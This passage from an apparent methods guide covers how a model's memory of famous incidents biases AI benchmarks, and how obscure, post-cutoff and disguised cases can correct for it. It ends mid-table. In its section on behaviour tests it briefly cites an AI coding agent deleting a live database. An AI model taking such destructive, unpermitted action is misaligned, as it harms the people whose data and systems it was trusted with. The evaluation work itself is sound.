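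A further experiment used four disasters from 2025 and 2026 and tested each model only on the ones it did not recognize. Giving the open-weight models the place and date did not increase false alarms, which went from 5.9% to 3.6%. When the researchers labelled the same images with the places and dates of well-known disasters, false alarms rose to 23.7%. This is strong evidence that the models' knowledge of particular disasters caused the errors. The evidence from proprietary models was less clear, because their false alarms rose from 1.4% to 3.5% even for disasters they had not recognized, and to 7.3% for famous ones. These models may have known something that the recognition questions did not reveal.

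Neither better evidence nor an instruction in the prompt removed the bias. Naming the place had three times as large an effect when the models saw images from before and after the disaster side by side as when they saw only the later image. An instruction to rely only on the image reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 points, but detection of real damage also fell by 21 points. Even when the prompt stated the true share of damaged buildings, an effect of 6.6 points remained.

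### Analysis of supplied material

Many tests built from incidents give the model evidence and ask for a conclusion, as the image study did. Memory should matter less in these tests because the model can work from the evidence. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this. When a search system gave the model a relevant document along with the question, accuracy depended much less on how many such documents the training text contained, though a mild dependence remained.

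One study of software vulnerabilities found no benefit from memory at all. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, built a test called CWE-Trace from 417 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, the models saw the code before and after the fix and had to say whether it was vulnerable. There were 628 samples from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. Eight off-the-shelf models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones. (The averages are below 50% because a missing answer counted as wrong.)

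Memory evidently did not help these models much, but they could hardly do the task at all. The best scored 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Several gave nearly the same answer regardless of the code. Without a hint about the type of weakness, DeepSeek-R1 called about 96% of the older samples vulnerable, whether or not they contained the fix, while GPT-4.1-mini called about 6% of them vulnerable. Since half the samples are vulnerable, answering in either way gives a score of about 50% on both old and new code. A stronger model that can tell vulnerable code from fixed code might also recognize a well-known vulnerability, and this result does not show how much that would help.

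The older samples may also have been harder, which could hide a benefit. Their vulnerable code averaged 109 lines, compared with 61 in the newer samples. The sets are small too, so chance alone could separate a guessing model's two scores by up to eight points in either direction.

In a second comparison, Zibaeirad and Vieira tested 15 models that they had trained further on public collections of vulnerabilities. These models did no better on vulnerabilities that appeared in those collections than on others. This result covers only the extra training, not what the models had learned about Linux from their pretraining data, which probably included much of its source code and many discussions of its flaws.

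The paper explains the lack of benefit by estimating that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples carried no usable signal, but its own counts support at most 49%. It lists 88 samples with the wrong type of weakness and 49 from a collection where, in the eight vulnerabilities checked, the training portion contained only safe code. These total 137 if no sample had both problems. The underlying point is still sound, because a shared identification number does not mean that the answer was in the training text.

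*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that five leading models did worse on average at detecting vulnerabilities in a company's private code, which was probably not in their training data, than at detecting publicly known ones in open-source Java code. The average F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found, was about 20 points lower on the private code. The share of warnings that were correct fell from 56% to 34%, and the drop was statistically significant for four of the five models.

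Memory is only one possible reason for the gap. Commercial code may follow unfamiliar conventions or contain different kinds of flaws. The share of correct warnings also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If 30% of the open-source samples were vulnerable and 15% of the commercial ones, that share would fall from 56% to about 34% for a detector with the same skill. Dozono and colleagues saw declines on every metric, so a difference in how common vulnerabilities are is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But they had only one private system, and their results were inconclusive when they split the open-source vulnerabilities by date. Their 20-point gap is best read as a rough upper limit on memory's contribution in that comparison.

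These studies suggest that memory helps most when a test asks for a fact or an outcome, because one remembered sentence can supply the whole answer. When a test asks for an analysis of supplied material, what the model remembers competes with the evidence in the prompt, and memory sometimes adds nothing to the score or makes the answer worse. A question about the cause of a well-known explosion falls in between, since the model may remember the official answer instead of working it out from the evidence.

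A tester can use these sizes to decide how many items to include. On factual questions, gaps of 10 to 30 points between prominent and obscure subjects are realistic. When accuracy is near 50%, a test needs about 95 items in each stratum to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and about 390 in each for a 10-point gap. The invented accident test, with 120 famous and 20 obscure items, would often miss a 20-point gap.

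### Tests of behaviour

Some tests recreate past incidents to see how an AI agent acts. For example, a tester might set up the conditions in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and check whether another agent does the same. If the agent recognizes the episode, it may recall that the deletion caused an outcry and leave the database alone. It might still delete something important in a situation nobody has written about, in which case the test would overstate its safety.

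No published study appears to have directly compared how a model acts in a notorious AI failure with how it acts in an equally risky situation that it doesn't recognize. Prominence could even lower scores, because a model that has read many retellings of a failure might continue the familiar story and repeat the mistake.

The closest evidence comes from two simulated rescue decisions in the disaster study. Chen and colleagues had the models send a single search-and-rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. One site had the name of the disaster's location and the other had the name of a control place. The models chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster location's name than when it had the control name, and 26 of the 27 models showed this difference. When the models decided about one site at a time, they sent a team to intact sites 7.8 points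 more often if the site had the disaster location's name.

A familiar name can therefore change what a model chooses to do, and in this experiment it led to worse choices. But the models picked from a short list of options, and the events were natural disasters and explosions rather than AI failures with an obvious lesson about how the model itself should behave.

A direct test could use the same design. The tester would write two versions of each situation, with the same tools, instructions and opportunities to do harm, and change only the details that identify the real event. The tester would also use recall probes to find out which models can recall the event. If the identifying details changed the behaviour of those models but not of the others, memory would be the likely reason. Detecting a fall in harmful actions from 20% to 10% would take about 200 situations in each version. Running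 one famous incident 200 times would not be enough, because the result might depend on something peculiar to that incident.

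## Draw obscure and recent cases

If a model's training data contains little or nothing about a case, its score on that case can't depend much on memory. Testers can find such cases among events that few people wrote about, events from after the training cutoff, and events with no published account. Each of these sources is selected in some way, so how testers draw the cases matters as much as where they come from.

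### A sampling procedure

The first step is to describe the target population in one sentence that gives the kind of event, the place and the years, such as "fires, explosions and toxic releases at American chemical plants from 2005 to 2024 that injured someone or stopped production". Without this description, no one can tell which cases are missing from the test.

The next step is to find the most complete register of those events, such as a regulator's list of mandatory reports or a court docket. For software vulnerabilities, one candidate is the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. It lists every vulnerability submitted to it, but NIST (2026) announced that from April 15 it would prioritize certain vulnerabilities when adding details such as affected products. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its analysts could not keep up. A tester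 should draw from all the entries, because the well-documented ones are now a selected group.

The next step is to sort the register's cases into groups by prominence. *ShadowBench* (2026) ranks Wikipedia subjects by a weighted sum of page views, references and article length, and takes similar numbers of questions from the top and bottom tenths. It includes only subjects whose articles have a standard information box and at least 15 sentences, so its bottom tenth is obscure only by Wikipedia's standards. A tester who starts from a register can include cases that have no Wikipedia article.

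Within each stratum, put the cases in random order and work down the list until there are enough usable ones. Record every rejected case and the reason. Skipping a case because it looks dull would bring salience bias back in. An invented draw might look like this:

| Stratum | On the register | Drawn | Usable | Average inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
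| Moderately reported | 360 | 100 | 80 | 0.22 |
| Obscure | 3,600 | 200 | 80 | 0.022 |

Here the tester rejected 120 of the 200 obscure accidents because nobody had established a cause. Giving the other 80 more weight doesn't make up for this. Li (2026) points out in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that when a rule is certain to exclude some cases, no reweighting of the rest can represent them. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, none built from incidents, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came from.

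A tester can still work out how different the excluded cases would have to be to change a ranking. Let $W$ be the excluded share of the population, and let $\Delta_O$ and $\Delta_U$ be one model's lead over another on the included and the excluded cases. For a score that averages over cases, the lead over the whole population is

$$\Delta = (1 - W)\,\Delta_O + W\,\Delta_U$$

The ranking reverses if the lead is smaller on the excluded cases than on the included ones by more than $\Delta_O / W$. At the rejection rates in the table, about 56% of the accidents on the register would yield no usable item. If one model leads by 5 points on the included accidents, the ranking reverses when the other model leads by more than 3.9 points on the excluded ones. A lead of 20 points would be much safer, because the other model would have to lead by about 16 points on the excluded accidents to reverse the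 ranking.

Li found one such reversal in a test of programs that predict links between entries in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The test left out 63% of the eligible entries, mostly rarer ones. Putting them back reversed the ranking of two programs on one measure, though not on another. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs, and it disappeared when Li weighted the excluded entries to be as well connected as the included ones.

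### Match famous and obscure cases

A random draw gives the average score in each stratum, but famous accidents tend to be deadlier than obscure ones and of different types. To separate the effects of these differences from those of memory, the tester can pair each famous case with an obscure one of the same type and similar severity and date. The register will often contain a suitable match outside the random sample. The tester can add it for this comparison but should leave it out of the population average.

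Both descriptions in a matched pair should also be about equally long and drawn from the same kind of official document. The length of the published record is a poor basis for matching cases, because fame itself produces longer records.

Suppose 30 of the 36 famous accidents can each be paired with an obscure one. The model gets both cases right in 14 pairs, only the famous one in 9, only the obscure one in 3 and neither in 4. Its accuracy is then (9 − 3)/30, or 20 percentage points, higher on the famous cases, with a margin of error of about 21 points. With so few famous accidents, matching each with several obscure ones helps reduce that margin. The comparison has to leave out the six famous accidents without a match, which are probably the deadliest.

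Finally, evaluators should run the recall probes on every case, including the obscure ones, which the model will probably recall less often. *RECAP* (2025), a method for extracting memorized text, recovered far fewer passages from GPT-4.1 for five little-read public-domain books than for popular ones.

If the model recalls an obscure case, the tester should keep the case and report its score separately. Dropping it would make the test depend on which models the tester happened to probe. Those models would lose cases they were likely to get right, unlike models added to the test later.

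### Chronologic

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied most of this procedure to books. They wanted to know whether a model can answer a question as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s might have. The correct answers come from texts published between 1831 and 1930, so a model that had memorized those texts could simply repeat the answers.

One set of 866 questions draws on 187 texts. The selection began with a random sample from Institutional Books, a digitized collection from Harvard's library, and excluded authors who are well known and often quoted online. Later additions, chosen for their neglected perspectives, included works by female authors, a former slave's autobiography, and books printed in English in cities such as Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

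To check for memorization, Underwood and colleagues took 16 of the books and chose 60 names that were fictional or too obscure to guess. They masked each name in a 100-word passage and asked four models to fill it in. The models got none right in 240 tries. The researchers then turned the names into multiple-choice questions and compared each model's success on a book's names with its benchmark score on the same book. Across 64 combinations of model and book, the correlation was −0.014.

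These results make large-scale memorization unlikely but don't rule it out. Each model saw only 60 names, so its true success rate could still be as high as 5%. With 64 combinations, the true correlation could also be about 0.2. Still, GPT-5.4, one of the four models, scored about 90 out of 100 on the benchmark's fill-in questions and 93 on its knowledge and inference questions. Memory of these particular books seems unlikely to explain much of that performance.

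Underwood and colleagues say that their collection is "not a probability sample". Rejecting famous authors is fine if little-known authors are the intended population, but it leaves no famous stratum for comparison. The deliberate additions are a bigger problem for estimating a population average, because nobody knows what chance each book had of being added. Evaluators who sample incidents can get the same diversity by making the neglected group a stratum, drawing from it at random at a higher rate, and recording that rate.

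Some bias would remain even then, since published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, as Underwood and colleagues acknowledge. They write that "it is now too late to create a genuinely sequestered test set" from the past. They have put only a sample of the questions online and recommend that test makers let researchers exclude particular books from a model's training.

### Write items from official reports

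For an obscure accident, an official investigation report may be the only good source. But it usually explains the cause throughout, so a tester who pastes it into a prompt gives away the answer.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, wrote detailed rules for this problem. In their benchmark, models propose explanations worth investigating, given only the facts. It has 988 cases from six fields, including 103 accidents investigated by the Chemical Safety Board or the National Transportation Safety Board. One AI agent writes each case description from the report, without searching for other material, and another checks it and sends it back if it fails.

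| Keep | Remove |
|---|---|
| The timeline, with exact times, instrument readings and operators' actions | The official probable cause |
| Equipment, weather and operating procedures | The agency's conclusions and recommendations |
| Maintenance and inspection history | Explanations that investigators worked out afterwards |
| Alarms and safeguards, and whether they worked | Words such as "caused" and "contributed to" |
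| Earlier warnings and near misses | |
| Physical evidence found afterwards | |

A description fails if it reveals the official cause, uses causal language, reads like a summary of findings, or contains too little for a reader to form a serious hypothesis. Suppose the report on the invented Calder Point explosion says a relief valve failed to open because corrosion had seized it. The description could say instead that investigators found the valve closed, with corrosion on its stem, and that its last inspection was five years earlier. It should also describe the other equipment in similar detail, because the model can guess that the valve matters if only the valve's inspection history appears.

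This sort of hint is hard to remove, because investigators write most about what they think went wrong. If the agency published a factual report before it settled on a cause, that is a better source. Otherwise, a tester can ask someone who hasn't seen the report to guess the likely cause from the headings and the amount of text on each component. If that person often guesses right, the selection of facts reveals the answer.

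Zhong and colleagues had experts check 60 cases from biomedicine, finance and social science, and 92% passed on every criterion, but the accident cases had no such check. The accident reports all came out in 2025 or later, but some of the accidents may be older, and news stories about them may be in a model's training data. Zhong and colleagues set no date limit for 146 computing outages because they thought the reports were unlikely to appear word for word in training text. But a model can recall what caused an outage without having memorized the report's exact words, and many of these reports came from major technology companies' blogs and widely used lists of outages.

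### What obscure cases cost

The rule against descriptions with too little information will reject obscure accidents more often than famous ones, because obscure accidents have thinner records. Testers face the same problem when they label cases. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), five security researchers labeled each vulnerability independently before discussing it, which is unusually careful. But they excluded cases with insufficient evidence from the set of interest, and these are probably the less publicized ones. It is better to mark such cases "unresolved" and report how many fall in each stratum.

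Obscure cases also have less certain answers, because fewer people have examined them. An error in the answer key can look like a lack of ability. If $a$ is the model's true accuracy, $e$ the share of wrong answers in the key, and $r$ the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong answer in the key, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)\,e\,r$$

Suppose the model is right about 80% of both famous and obscure accidents, and the answer key is wrong for 2% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. On open questions about causes, two wrong answers rarely match, so $r$ is close to zero. The model would score about 78% on the famous accidents and 64% on the obscure ones. A tester might attribute the 14-point gap to memory, although it comes entirely from errors in the key.

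Audits of software vulnerability datasets show how inaccurate labels can be. Most large datasets label any function (a named block of code) as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, even though fixes often change harmless code too. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, combined their own checks with those of an earlier study. In six of the seven existing datasets, only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. The exception, at 94%, was a small dataset that experts had labelled by hand. But human labelling doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the dataset with the lowest figure had also relied on human annotators.

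*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which AI agents rebuilt old software and tried to trigger each reported flaw before and after the fix. Of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable, the agents confirmed the label for 57%, corrected it for 19%, left 22% undecided and could not test the rest. Two human reviewers, who did not know the agents' decisions, each examined the same 581 cases. Together they supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the corrections. Neither audit compares famous and obscure vulnerabilities, so it remains unknown how much worse the labels are for obscure ones.

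Wrong labels can also raise a score. When Zhang and Chen tested five detectors against the corrected labels, F1 fell for all five on both datasets, by 4 to 27 points on one and 5 to 9 on the other. Part of the fall may come from the smaller number of vulnerable functions, since F1 depends on how common they are. The same could happen in a test about accidents if early news stories blamed the wrong component and the answer key repeated the mistake, because a model that had learned the mistake would be marked correct.

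Having two people establish each answer independently helps expose these errors. If each person is wrong with probability $e$ and they seldom make the same mistake, they agree on about $(1 - e)^2$ of the cases. Agreement of 96% on famous accidents and 64% on obscure ones would suggest error rates of 2% and 20%, as in the example. A third reviewer can help the two settle their disagreements, and the tester can then score the model again. If the gap between its scores on famous and obscure accidents shrinks, errors in the key caused part of that gap.

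The reviewers shouldn't see the model's answers, and they should check the items it got right as well as the ones it got wrong. Checking only the items it got wrong would find only the errors that hurt the model, so correcting them would inflate its score. Double review can't catch a mistake in the official record if both reviewers relied on it. For obscure accidents, it may be hard to find two people who know the type of plant well enough.

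### Cases from after the cutoff

A model can't remember a case that happened after its training cutoff, provided the tester leaves a margin after the stated date, but recent cases are still a selected sample. The cases a tester can find soon after they happen are mostly those that made the news, and those with an established cause were probably either simple or important enough to be investigated quickly. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with forecasting questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports. Reporters cover things that happened more than things that didn't, and they write less about a company after it closes, so fewer questions are about its later results. On one set of yes-or-no questions written this way, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

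Drawing recent cases at random from a register reduces salience bias, but the obscure ones may not have a reliable answer for a year or more. By then, newer models may have been trained on text about them.

The tester should record both when the event happened and when the answer became public. The Chemical Safety Board's summary of the Martinez refinery fire appeared a year after the fire. Training data that ended between the two dates could include coverage of the fire but not that summary, though the press might have reported the likely cause earlier.

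A difference between scores before and after the cutoff also doesn't measure memory alone. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that accuracy would vary with distance from the cutoff even if the model knew no outcomes, because its legitimate background knowledge varies too. For example, a model may not know about a safety rule introduced after its training. Comparing its results with those of a later-cutoff model on the same cases helps separate the two effects.

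Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, ask users of their vulnerability test to report two scores, one for all the test cases and one for only those published after the model's cutoff. The test contains about 30,600 pieces of Java code. These are the results for four models on a sample of 200, with the share of the full test set that predates each model's cutoff:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Published by the cutoff | F1, all cases | F1, post-cutoff cases |
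|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models did better on the post-cutoff cases, but their figures show that DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse. They suggest that the older cases may be harder, though the difference could also be due to chance. If the sample has the same mix of older and newer cases as the full set, only about 25 of GPT-4o's 200 cases predate its cutoff, so a few answers could account for the difference.

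Reporting both scores is still good practice because it shows readers whether a result depends on older cases. But the score for all cases includes the post-cutoff ones, so a separate score for the older cases would show the gap more clearly. Each model also has its own set of post-cutoff cases, so a fair ranking needs a common set from after the latest cutoff of any model in the test.

### Leaks through web search

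An AI agent that can search the web during the test may find the answer even if the model has never read about the case. Testers often limit the search to pages from before the event. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They limited Google and DuckDuckGo searches to pages from before each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and used a language model to look for later information in them.

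| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that gave strong evidence of the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The language model's ratings matched people's on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Older questions had more leaks. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025.

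Some pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old articles with links to recent news beside them, or had the wrong date. A page could also reveal the answer by what it left out, like a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this helps a model by having it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With leak-free pages, the model scored 0.24, about the same as predicting 50% every time. With only the pages that gave strong or direct evidence, it scored 0.11. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary test, because they chose questions for which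 Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

A second filter removes most of the leaks. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had another model read each search result and discard those with information from after the cutoff date. This model didn't receive the question, so it couldn't give hints about the answer. Only 1.37% of the remaining results contained a leak. But an agent could receive up to 20 results per question. If leaks occur independently, about 24% of full sets of 20 would include at least one.

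Filtering by date also can't correct the order of search results, which reflects what people now consider important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) scores the system once without the questions where a leak may have occurred and once as if it had predicted 50% on them. Excluding them probably removes many of the famous cases, since those have the most later coverage, so both scores are worth reporting. The safest choice is to turn off search or restrict it to an archive saved before the outcome was known.

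### Obscure, post-cutoff or unpublished

Unpublished cases, such as those in a company's internal incident log, offer the best protection against a model remembering what happened. But they usually come from one organization, which decides which ones to release, and outsiders can't check the answers. Sending the cases to a commercial model gives them to its developer, so the tester should first get an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

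| | Obscure cases | Post-cutoff cases | Unpublished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible memory of the case | Some, if a short report is online | None, if the cutoff is right | None, unless the records leaked |
| Main selection bias | Cases missing from the register or without a usable record | Newsworthy and quickly resolved cases | Cases that one organization recorded and released |
| Quality of the answers | Uncertain, with few experts to check them | Often provisional | Depends on the organization's own investigation |
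| Supply | Large | Small for recent models | Depends on access |
| Useful life | Until the items or detailed accounts spread online | Until a newer model has read about them | As long as they stay private |
| Best use | Estimating average accuracy over a population | Checking whether memory raised the score on older cases | Choosing a model for that organization's own work |

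## Disguise famous cases

Some tests, such as those of how well a model diagnoses severe accidents, have to use famous cases, because severe accidents are rare and most of them become famous. Cases from after the models' training cutoffs can't always replace them. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI agents that trade Chinese stocks, points out that models with different cutoffs may have no usable period in common.

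The tester can instead disguise a famous accident by changing the names, dates and other details that identify it. If the model doesn't recognize the accident, it has to work from the evidence in the prompt.

### Why an instruction to forget is not enough

Telling the model to ignore what it knows would be much easier than disguising a case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, and about 275 were settled after every cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If they had obeyed, they would have forecast about equally well on both sets.

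The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder for models to suppress. If so, the instruction works worst on the cases where salience bias is largest.

Human forecasters did only slightly worse on the newer questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' larger gap. The humans' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.011. With the instruction, the gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide another check, because they came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly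 better on questions that were new to both.

A model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it obeyed an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. The reasoning models explained their forecasts step by step, and 98.8% of the explanations didn't mention anything after that date. Their gap was still 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary models.

### Write the disguised version

The tester should change whatever identifies the case and keep whatever an expert would need to answer the question. For the invented explosion at Calder Point, which happened because corrosion had seized a relief valve, the changes might look like this:

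| Original detail | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| The Norvane plant at Calder Point | A chemical plant run by "Company A" |
| March 14, 2014, 09:40 | Day 1, 09:40 |
| Six workers died | Several workers died |
| A witness's widely quoted description of the noise | A plain statement that witnesses heard a loud bang |
| The valve was closed, with corrosion on its stem | Unchanged |
| The last valve inspection was five years earlier | Unchanged |

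Placeholders such as "Company A" are safe but make the text less natural. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text, which keeps more information than a summary would. But a swapped-in real name can bring its own associations. Naming a well-known disaster site made image models report damage that wasn't there, so an invented name is better than another real plant's.

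False dates can cause the same problem. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models the US economic data that had been available in a particular month and asked for eight hypotheses about the direction of the market. Each month had four versions:

| Version | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Revealed | The data, the real date and other clues to the period |
| Date only | The data and the real date, without the other clues |
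| Masked | The data alone |
| False date | The real data, labelled with a date five and a half years away |

Jia then measured how much more often each model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, including six from the 2008–09 financial crisis, than in 36 calm ones. In ten models, adding the real date to the masked version widened this difference by 14 to 42 percentage points. The same ten models also followed the false date. The difference was 16 to 50 points larger when Jia sorted their answers by the false dates than by the true ones. When given a date in late 2008, these models predicted a fall more often, even if the data came from a calm month.

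A tester who tries to disguise a bank failure by moving it to September 2008 could remind the model of that year's financial crisis. Relative dates such as "day 1" avoid this. If the case needs calendar dates, for example because it depends on the season, the tester can move every date by the same small amount, which preserves the intervals between events.

A model can still work out the date after it has been removed. From the masked data, GPT-5.5 named the correct year for all the months before its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 5 for 95% of them, and Qwen3.6-27B for only 9%. Jia therefore treats the masked results as lower bounds on what the models know.

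It also helps to remove clues in stages. For GPT-5.4-mini, the crisis–calm difference was 33.8 points larger in the revealed version than in the masked one. A tester with only those two versions might have attributed the whole increase to the date. The date-only version showed that the date accounted for 14.4 points and the other clues for 19.4.

Numbers are the hardest details to disguise, because they can both identify a case and explain it. In Ye's experiment, models often recognized companies from financial figures alone. For an accident, the tester can round the death toll and the cost of the damage, since neither affects the diagnosis. Pressures, temperatures and times between alarms usually have to stay unchanged.

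### Check the disguise

Testers can check a disguise by asking experts to identify the cause from the disguised version. If the experts reach a different cause from the official one, the tester has probably removed or changed something that matters. Each expert should see only one version of a case, and the tester should ask afterwards whether they recognized it. An expert who knows the Calder Point explosion could give the right cause even if the disguise had destroyed the evidence for it.

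The tester also has to check that the model no longer recognizes the case. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) built this check into a forecasting test based on five news events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and the dispute over TikTok's American business. For each event, they replaced the names and shifted all dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the event. If a model named only the type of event, the researchers changed more details and repeated the check, for up to five rounds. They rejected any event that a model could still name. Finally, they compared the disguised text with the original and repaired any damage.

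Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' prediction scores by an average of only 1.0 point out of 100. Memory may have contributed little to those scores, or the models may have recognized some of the disguised events anyway. One of the five events, an escalating American tariff dispute, is hard to make anonymous.

When a test asks a model to predict when something would happen, shifting the dates unfairly lowers the score of a model that recognizes the event and gives the real date. The disguise should therefore keep the correct answer unchanged, unless the tester wants to detect whether the model is relying on memory. To do that, the tester can change the evidence so that a different cause is correct and see whether the model still gives the famous one.

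Replacing names automatically is rarely enough. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of disguising transcripts of companies' calls with investors. A standard program that replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders left 67% of the companies identifiable to GPT-4o-mini. In the other method, a language model masked the text and another model tried to identify the company or the date. If it succeeded, the text was paraphrased and tested again, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could then identify only 9% of the companies. The program had replaced about 19% of the text, while placeholders made up about 12% of the other version, so the amount of text removed is a poor measure of how well a disguise works.

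GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably recognize more of these companies, so the tester should run the naming probe with every model in the test. If a model still recognizes a case after several rounds, it's better to mark the case than to drop it. The hardest cases to disguise are probably the most famous, and dropping them would change which events the famous stratum represents.

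### SchrodingerRepo

The most complete experiment with disguised cases is *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. An AI agent must fix each bug without making existing tests fail. The projects are popular, and the bug reports, fixes and discussions have been public for years.

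The team began with a staged recall test. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces and revealed them to the model in rounds, from the vaguest to the most specific. The model also saw the task's ID, but not the project's files, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked the model's response for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They recorded whether the model had named the affected files or functions, described the logic of the fix, or reproduced parts of the fix or its tests.

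Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the fix or the tests. The lower figure is stronger evidence of memory because a model can often guess which file is involved from a few words about the bug. Chen and colleagues report no control with bugs from after the models' training cutoffs, which would show how often that happens.

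Their system, SchrodingerRepo, then disguised the tasks in four ways:

1. A language model rewrote the bug report, and another checked that nothing essential was missing.
2. The system gave the project's files, functions and variables new names, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". A translator showed the agent the new names while the computer ran the real code.
3. The system changed the order of functions and classes within the relevant files.
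4. An AI agent rewrote the code around the bug in a different form that behaved the same way.

For the reordered and rewritten code, the team ran the project's tests to confirm that everything that had worked still worked and that the bug was still there. Human reviewers also compared 100 disguised tasks of each type with the originals. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved, averaged over three differently disguised versions:

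| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its larger loss isn't comparable with the others. New names caused most of the drop in scores. Rewriting the bug report lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and didn't lower the scores of two other models. A tester who only paraphrased the question would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

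The agents also took 62% to 116% more actions on the disguised tasks. For the two models whose actions the paper breaks down, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and reading code. One agent fixed a bug in the web framework Django in 37 actions, but took 217 to reach the same fix when the task was disguised.

These losses could mean that the disguise kept the model from relying on memory, or that it made the code harder to understand. To find out which, the team disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model can't have memorized those fixes, so any loss on them would have to come from added difficulty. It solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, but took 8% more actions with it.

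This supports the view that memory caused the losses on the older tasks, but the test was small and covered only one model. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks. A quarter of 19 would be four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Part of the loss may also come from general familiarity with Django rather than memory of particular fixes. That familiarity would help with a Django bug reported tomorrow, so its effect on the score isn't an error if the test is meant to predict performance on new bugs in well-known projects. Disguising new bugs from the same projects would show how much familiarity contributes to the loss.

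### Separate lost memory from added difficulty

Without a comparison on unfamiliar cases, a lower score after disguising a famous case could mean that the model lost help from memory, that the disguise made the task harder, or both. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which uses language models to discover equations from data, replaced the meaningful names in a set of known equations with generic labels. Results got worse, and the paper attributes this both to a harder task and to less help from memorized equations. The drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

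A tester also cannot assume that a disguise will affect scores on one test as it did on another. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) anonymized the questions in several ordinary benchmarks. All five models did as well or better on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but scores fell sharply on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents.

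The tester therefore needs four scores, for famous and unfamiliar cases, each with and without the disguise. Suppose the disguise has these effects in the invented accident test:

| | Original | Disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous accidents | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
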